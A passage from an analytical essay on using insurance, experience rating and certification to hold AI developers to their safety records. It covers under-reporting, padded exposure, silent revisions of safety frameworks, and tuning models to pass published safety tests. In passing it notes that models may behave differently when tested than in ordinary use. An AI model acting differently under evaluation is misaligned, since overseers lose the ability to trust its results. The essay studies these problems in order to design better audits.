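Giving more weight to other developers' records reduces both problems, because the developer has less influence on its own baseline. Yardstick competition leaves out the developer's own record altogether. For HFC-23, Schneider proposed an ambitious emission benchmark, which has a similar effect. A baseline based on peers can still be updated quickly as long as their records are recent. However, it is less accurate, because frontier developers are few and have different customers.

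An insurer or certifier can promise not to reset the baseline for several years, so that the developer keeps its full reward during that time. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner never does worse by being able to commit, because it could always commit to whatever it would have done anyway. They suggest that planners rarely commit because a promise may not be credible, a new planner may not honour the old one's promises, long plans take a lot of work to design, and new information keeps arriving. The last reason applies especially to AI.

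Committing to a baseline also makes inflating it more profitable, because the distortion lasts longer. Suppose a certifier fixes the baseline for five years and then resets it to the average of the last three years. Avoiding an incident in the first two years earns the developer the full *b*. Avoiding one in the fifth year also earns *b*, but it lowers the baseline by a third of an incident in each of the next five years, which costs 1.43*b*. The developer would do better to postpone its improvements until the new term. A credit for past improvement, like the 75% that Medicare will give when it rebases, would cut that cost to 0.36*b*, and giving half the weight to an outside figure would cut it to 0.72*b*. Both are less than *b*, so either change would make the improvement worthwhile again.

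The certifier could commit to a procedure for revising the baseline instead of promising a fixed number. Freixas and colleagues cite Bengt Holmström's finding that committing to a revision procedure is generally better than fixing targets, despite the ratchet effect. For AI, the contract could allow immediate changes after a capability test or a shift in peers' records, but not because the developer had a good year. The capability test should measure the model's abilities without its safeguards. Otherwise a developer that installed better safeguards would get a stricter baseline.

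Random audits don't delay updates, and they work well against selective reporting. An auditor can randomly sample raw logs from the reference period and later years and apply one definition of an incident to both. Delayed safeguards are harder to catch, but internal records may show when a safeguard passed its tests and when the developer switched it on. Timing was also revealing in Lincoln's case, because the mill reduced its generation shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five days.

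The penalty must be large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection. If an auditor would catch a delay 10% of the time, only a penalty above $1.29 million will deter a developer that gains $129,000 from it. A small developer may be unable to pay that, as Rumford was. The insurer could hold back part of each year's reward until an auditor has checked the reference period, so that it would have less to recover from a developer that has run out of money.

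| Remedy | Ratchet effect | Baseline inflation | Conflict with quick updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past reference period | Little help | Strong protection, but only the first time | Serious, because old data may not fit the new model |
| Peer data | Helps in proportion to its weight | Helps in proportion to its weight | Small if peers' records are recent |
| Fixed baseline for several years | Strong protection early in the term | Makes it more profitable | Serious, unless a reopener applies |
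| Agreed rule for revisions | Helps if good performance can't trigger a change | Little help with the first baseline | Small if capability tests can trigger a change |
| Random audits | No help | Good against selective reporting, weaker against delay | None |

An insurer can avoid most of the problem by charging for expected losses and keeping any bonus for improvement smaller than the charge per expected incident. A certifier has no such charge, so it should measure any improvement it rewards against an outside figure and use the developer's own past record mainly to decide when to investigate.

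## How can a developer make its record look better than it is?

When an insurer charges for expected losses, a developer loses most of its reason to make its past record look bad, but it gains a reason to hide current incidents. In the example with a $10,000 bonus and a $20,000 charge per expected incident, avoiding one incident was worth $14,750 to the developer. Hiding one is worth the same, because the insurer sees only what the developer records. A certifier has a similar problem, since a developer with too many incidents can keep its certificate by recording fewer of them.

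Suppose Developer A has 8 serious incidents in a quarter, with its usual ten units of exposure. It can improve its incident rate without preventing any of them:

| What Developer A does | Recorded incidents | Exposure | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records everything correctly | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Leaves two incidents unreported | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Relabels two incidents as minor | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
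| Adds ten units of harmless traffic | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Does all three | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |

Doing all three cuts the recorded rate by 75%. A developer can also tune its model to the tests a certifier uses, or rewrite the standard an auditor applies.

### Unreported and relabelled incidents

Car insurers face this problem, which actuaries call "hunger for bonus". Drivers pay for small repairs themselves instead of reporting them, because a claim would cost them their no-claims discount. If a claim would raise a driver's premium by $200 a year for three years, the driver saves money by not reporting any damage below $600. By the same reasoning, Developer A gains by quietly compensating any customer whose loss is below $14,750, even if the insurer would have paid. The insurer avoids paying those claims, but it loses data on small, frequent incidents that would have helped it predict the next year's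 losses.

A developer can make its record look better by relabelling incidents without removing them from the log. It can call a serious incident minor, blame it on an exceptional attack, or count twenty failures with one cause as a single incident.

Workers' compensation offers good evidence on both practices, because researchers can ask workers about injuries they didn't claim for. A study in British Columbia, summarised by the Institute for Work & Health (2021), surveyed 699 people who had had a work-related injury or illness in the past three years. Of those who lost at least two days of work, 54% didn't submit a claim. About 40% of these non-claimants didn't know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, and 36% thought a claim wasn't worth the trouble or already had sick pay. Only 14% mentioned pressure or fear of trouble, including pressure from colleagues afraid of losing a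 bonus.

The study estimated that between 3.7% and 13.0% of the people surveyed had experienced *claim suppression*, in which an employer discourages workers from reporting or claiming. The lower figure is based on 26 people who lost two or more days of work and didn't claim because their employer pressured them or they feared getting into trouble. The higher figure includes everyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them, including some who claimed anyway. The researchers think the lower end is more likely.

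To look for relabelling, the researchers had the insurer's staff review 1,043 claims it had accepted as involving no lost time. Between 4.1% and 12.1% showed signs that the worker had missed work. A similar study in Manitoba found between 14.3% and 35.1%. The files can't show whether anyone mislabelled these claims deliberately.

Among employers whose workers described suppression, 41% paid bonuses for an accident-free workplace, compared with 6% of the others. This doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the suppression, but an AI developer would be unwise to reward its engineers for a quarter without incidents.

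Under-reporting also distorts comparisons between companies. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites research in which 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% at those with a good one. At those rates, 19% of injuries are reported in a poor climate and 53% in a good one, so a company with a poor climate could have 2.8 times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still have the same record.

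### Did experience rating make work safer?

An employer can reduce its recorded claims by preventing injuries or by managing the claims, and experience rating seems to encourage both. *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices* (Thomason and Pozzebon, 2002) studied about 450 firms in Quebec. Experience-rated firms were more likely than others to take measures against injury and disease. They were also more likely to challenge claims and hurry injured workers through rehabilitation.

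The systematic reviews of experience rating are moderately favourable. Tompa, Cullen and McLeod's *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (2012) found moderate evidence from six studies that introducing experience rating is associated with fewer injuries, and from seven studies that stronger experience rating is associated with fewer and less severe injuries. A later review of many kinds of safety measure, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found no clear evidence for economic incentives, but by its own account it missed some of the studies in earlier reviews.

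Deaths are a better test of safety than claims because an employer can hardly hide them. *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation* (Bruce and Atkins, 1993) examined fatality rates in Ontario's forestry and construction industries when they moved from flat premiums to experience rating. Bruce and Atkins report strong support for their prediction that employers would put more resources into safety. This is the best evidence that experience rating prevented real harm, although it comes from two dangerous industries in one province.

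*Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) reports more mixed results. It followed 4,293 firms in British Columbia that first became subject to experience rating in 1986 or 1987. Total claims fell by 8.1%, but claims for long-term disability rose by 33.3%. The estimate for deaths was a fall of 12.8%, but it is so uncertain that the true change could be a large fall or a large rise.

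Long-term claims are rare but expensive. At the paper's average claim rates and costs, the additional long-term claims would cost about $13,000 a year per 1,000 workers, while the fall in other claims would save about $10,000. An insurer that looked only at the number of claims would have seen an improvement even though its expected costs rose.

The program's rules may be partly responsible. The program counted only costs paid within a 30-month window, but more than half the cost of long-term disability benefits came after the first three years. Campolieti and colleagues suggest that employers disputed long-term claims and tried to mask minor ones. Masking could explain the fall in minor claims, but it is less clear why disputing long-term claims would make them more common. About 90% of the firms entered the program in the same year, so some other change in the province could also have contributed.

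Later research in Ontario found more signs of claims management. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that firms facing larger premium adjustments had fewer lost-time claims but more claims without lost time, more denied claims, and more claims that reopened after the employer's financial responsibility had ended. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* tracked 21,558 Ontario firms from 1998 to 2007. Claim rates fell after the province strengthened experience rating in 2004, but the declines were in line with longer-term trends.

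The 2016 report also compares the two provinces' designs, using data on 6,600 organisations in British Columbia and 13,000 in Ontario. Ontario paid rebates and imposed surcharges at the end of each year, while British Columbia adjusted premiums gradually. Claims fell further and faster in Ontario, but the effect lasted longer in British Columbia. Emile Tompa, who led the study, thinks a gradual scheme may reduce firms' temptation to manage claims aggressively for a short period, but may also give them too little reason to make expensive improvements.

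Experience rating therefore probably prevented some injuries, but probably fewer than the recorded improvement suggests. The percentages don't carry over to AI, where concealment may well be easier. An injured worker knows about the injury, and a doctor often records it, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. The lesson about the cost window still applies, so an AI insurer should count an incident's full cost whenever it emerges. Otherwise, a developer could gain by dragging out a lawsuit until the rating period has closed.

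### Padded exposure

A developer can also lower its incident rate by adding low-risk exposure. With 8 incidents in 10 units of exposure, Developer A's rate is 0.8. If its agents spend another 10 units creating and deleting empty files, the rate halves to 0.4, though the agents are no safer. Measuring exposure in irreversible actions doesn't prevent this, because deleting an empty file is irreversible.

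An insurer that charges per unit of exposure has some protection against padding, since 20 units at a rate of 0.4 still give 8 expected incidents. Developer A can still gain by stopping the padding once the insurer has set the price. Its exposure then falls to 10 units, so the insurer charges for 10 × 0.4 = 4 incidents but has to pay for 8. A certifier that looks only at the rate has no protection.

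Workers' compensation insurers measure exposure by payroll. They base premiums on an employer's estimated payroll, then adjust them at the end of the year to match the actual payroll. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests that AI insurance could work the same way. This would catch a developer that understated its usage, but it wouldn't catch padding. The insurer would correctly find at the end of the year that Developer A's exposure had fallen to 10 units, and would refund half the premium.

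The remedy is to weight exposure by risk class. Suppose pooled records show 0.8 incidents per unit of ordinary work and 0.01 per unit of harmless traffic. With the padding included, the insurer expects

10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.01 = 8.1 incidents.

Developer A's 8 incidents are now about 1% fewer than expected, so the padding has gained it almost nothing. Setting the weights requires data from several developers, though. A developer could also classify harmless actions as ordinary work, so an outsider should write the classification rules and test them on raw logs.

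### Tuning to the tests that count

When a certificate depends on test results, a developer can train its model to pass those particular tests. Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of dangerous requests, including 50 of the 500 in a published test. If the developer trains it to refuse those 50, the model gets a perfect score, though it may still answer nearly 10% of other dangerous requests.

Such training isn't always cheating. If the model also learns to refuse similar requests, it has become safer. A certifier can check this by testing the model on new requests the developer has never seen. By the rule given earlier for clean records, if the model fails on 10% of such requests, a test of about 30 has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If it fails on 1%, the test needs about 300 requests for the same chance. The certifier also has to keep writing new requests, because a developer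 that sees the old ones can train on them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria from gaming and letting auditors define the metrics instead of just validating the company's choices. Even secret tests are limited, because models may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

The Illinois and California audits check a developer against commitments that it wrote itself, so a developer can also improve its result by weakening those commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how often developers do this without clearly telling readers. The study collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. It counted a change as material if the change altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure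 or consequences. It then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes:

| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment, or its general class, had changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
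| Which commitment or class had changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Under Zhu's strict measure, which combines the last two groups, 64% of the changes were "silent". xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

In one example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research originally referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version referred only to "historical rates", which removed both the number and the fixed period that such a threshold needs, yet the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to continue enabling external research and government access. The next version reduced this to a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change.

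Anthropic's restructured policy of February 2026 made 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent by the strict measure and 27 were not mentioned at all. One unmentioned change dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer to publish *redlines*, which mark every change in the text. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

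Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This is less bad than it sounds, because developers also added 173 commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%. Zhu also coded any change that went in both directions as a weakening. More troublingly, 70% of weakenings were silent on the strict measure, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone intended to hide them, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

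The measurement is open to doubt, partly because no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Agreement between coders on whether an account described a change fully or only in part was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, though it was much higher on whether an account mentioned a change at all. The silent share also fell from 64% to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments. The safest conclusion is that a reader who relies on developers' summaries will miss many changes, but the exact percentage is less certain.

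California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog. Zhu argues that a developer can meet either duty without identifying each change, and proposes requiring a list of every material change that states whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A certifier can protect itself more simply by judging the developer against the version of the framework in force when the certificate began. The developer could tighten its commitments at any time, but a weaker version would count only after the certifier had approved it.

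### When the developer chooses its certifier

A developer can look for a certifier that applies the standard leniently. Under most proposals for independent verification organisations, the developer would choose and pay its verifier. Examples include the FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, and a pilot in Connecticut with up to five such organisations. Weil, a law professor, compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop for the agency that would give them the most favourable rating. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but Weil replies that this requires expertise that governments lack, which was the reason for using private verifiers.

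A developer that can choose its certifier can make its record look better even if every certifier is honest. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one certifier's assessment by luck. If the developer tries five certifiers and publishes only the best result, its chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Defenders of developer-paid testing point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has a good reputation even though manufacturers pay it to test their products. Weil answers that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and they lost money if it approved something dangerous. Weil adds that the people who buy a tested product today are usually those it might hurt, so they want strict tests, whereas a frontier model may harm people who never chose to use it.

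Weil therefore proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. The insurers would assess the developers' safety, and would lose their own money if they approved a dangerous developer.

This gives the verifier a better motive, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer that ignored the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster in the earlier example would have a 99% chance of going a decade without paying for one. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

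The workers' compensation evidence suggests that mandatory insurance with experience-rated premiums also gives the developer a stronger reason to hide incidents. Such insurance addresses the certifier's conflict of interest, but the insurer still depends on a record that the developer keeps.

Brundage and colleagues would keep independent auditors but require them to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and developers. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign auditors at random from a public register. Developers could then no longer choose their auditors, although the system would still need enough competent ones.

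### The lesson from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would be good verifiers, because they think cyber insurers, which have had similar incentives for more than two decades, have done little to reduce their customers' risk.

At first, cyber insurers lacked data. Companies generally had to report breaches of personal data but not ransomware or espionage, which they kept quiet about to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

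Cyber insurers also struggled to judge how well a customer protected itself. Questionnaires missed important details, such as how a company had configured its multi-factor authentication, so insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. Companies with better security often got no discount. Many insurers kept using questionnaires because brokers and clients objected to more intrusive checks and could take their business elsewhere. Trout is more optimistic and says cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, but that may describe the better insurers.

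Insurers didn't always learn from their own claims, because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place. Those records could have been used against the client in court. An AI insurer could likewise help a developer limit its legal liability without making its models safer.

Weil's mandate partly addresses this criticism, because a developer facing a demanding insurer couldn't go without cover, though it could still switch to a less demanding insurer. The mutual that Trout favours would prevent such switching if it covered all the major developers, but those developers would then collectively own their verifier.

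Each side has a good case, but for different risks. Insurers are likely to assess frequent, visible losses well, because mistakes soon cost them money. The history of cyber insurance is a reason for pessimism about losses that are rare or hard to attribute to AI. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with mandatory reporting, which would also give insurers some of the data they need.

### Making concealment harder

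Mandatory reporting works best when it depends on outcomes that are hard to relabel. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* describes the American rules, under which employers must report a death within eight hours and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. An AI rule could require developers to report a death, a financial loss above a set amount, or unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The insurance contract should require the developer to send the insurer the same reports, since the public version may be anonymous. Developers can't report incidents they don't notice, but simple definitions should reduce unintentional omissions.

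American law also prohibits employers from punishing workers who report injuries. An AI developer's employees may be the only people who know that an incident occurred, so similar protection could reveal a great deal with little burden. Reporting differs between companies with good and poor safety climates, which suggests that a company's culture matters as well as the law.

An auditor can often catch relabelled incidents by random sampling, but is much less likely to find unrecorded ones that way. Suppose Developer A classifies 200 events as minor when 10 of them were in fact serious. An auditor who examines 50 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10. But if 8 unrecorded incidents occurred among the agents' ten million actions, a random sample of 100,000 actions has only an 8% chance of including one. The auditor should instead have access to the logs, search them for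 likely signs of trouble, such as large deletions, and compare the logs with refunds and customer complaints.

A second list of incidents can also show roughly how many are missing from the developer's log. Suppose the log has 8 incidents, a survey of the developer's business customers finds 6, and 3 are on both lists. The log contains half of the incidents that customers reported. If the two lists are independent, there were about 16 incidents in total (8 × 6 / 3). Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so the true total may be higher.

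**Audit levels.** An audit report should state how much deception the auditor could have detected. Brundage and colleagues call their four levels AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
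| 2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

An insurer with a level 1 or level 2 audit should therefore treat the developer's incident count as a minimum. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with stated conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

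**Penalties.** If a developer has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $147,500 per hidden incident to outweigh the gain from hiding it, by the same arithmetic as for delayed safeguards. At that chance, a $1 million fine would offset the gain from only about seven hidden incidents. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people, so an insurer or certifier would probably need stronger penalties in its own contract.

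Some evidence suggests that penalties work. A systematic review reported by the AWCBC, the association of Canadian workers' compensation boards, found that safety inspections reduce injuries when they end in citations or penalties. OHS Insider's *Final Report on Ontario Workers Comp Reform Released* reports that Ontario's review of workers' compensation funding said the province should continue experience rating only if it committed enough resources to detecting and punishing abuse.

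Insurers can also refuse to pay claims when a policyholder has broken the policy's terms. This would deter concealment, but victims could go uncompensated because the developer lied. In a mandatory scheme, the insurer should pay victims first, then recover the money from the developer, along with any discount it gained by hiding incidents. A much smaller penalty for incidents reported late but voluntarily would encourage the developer to correct the record before an auditor does.
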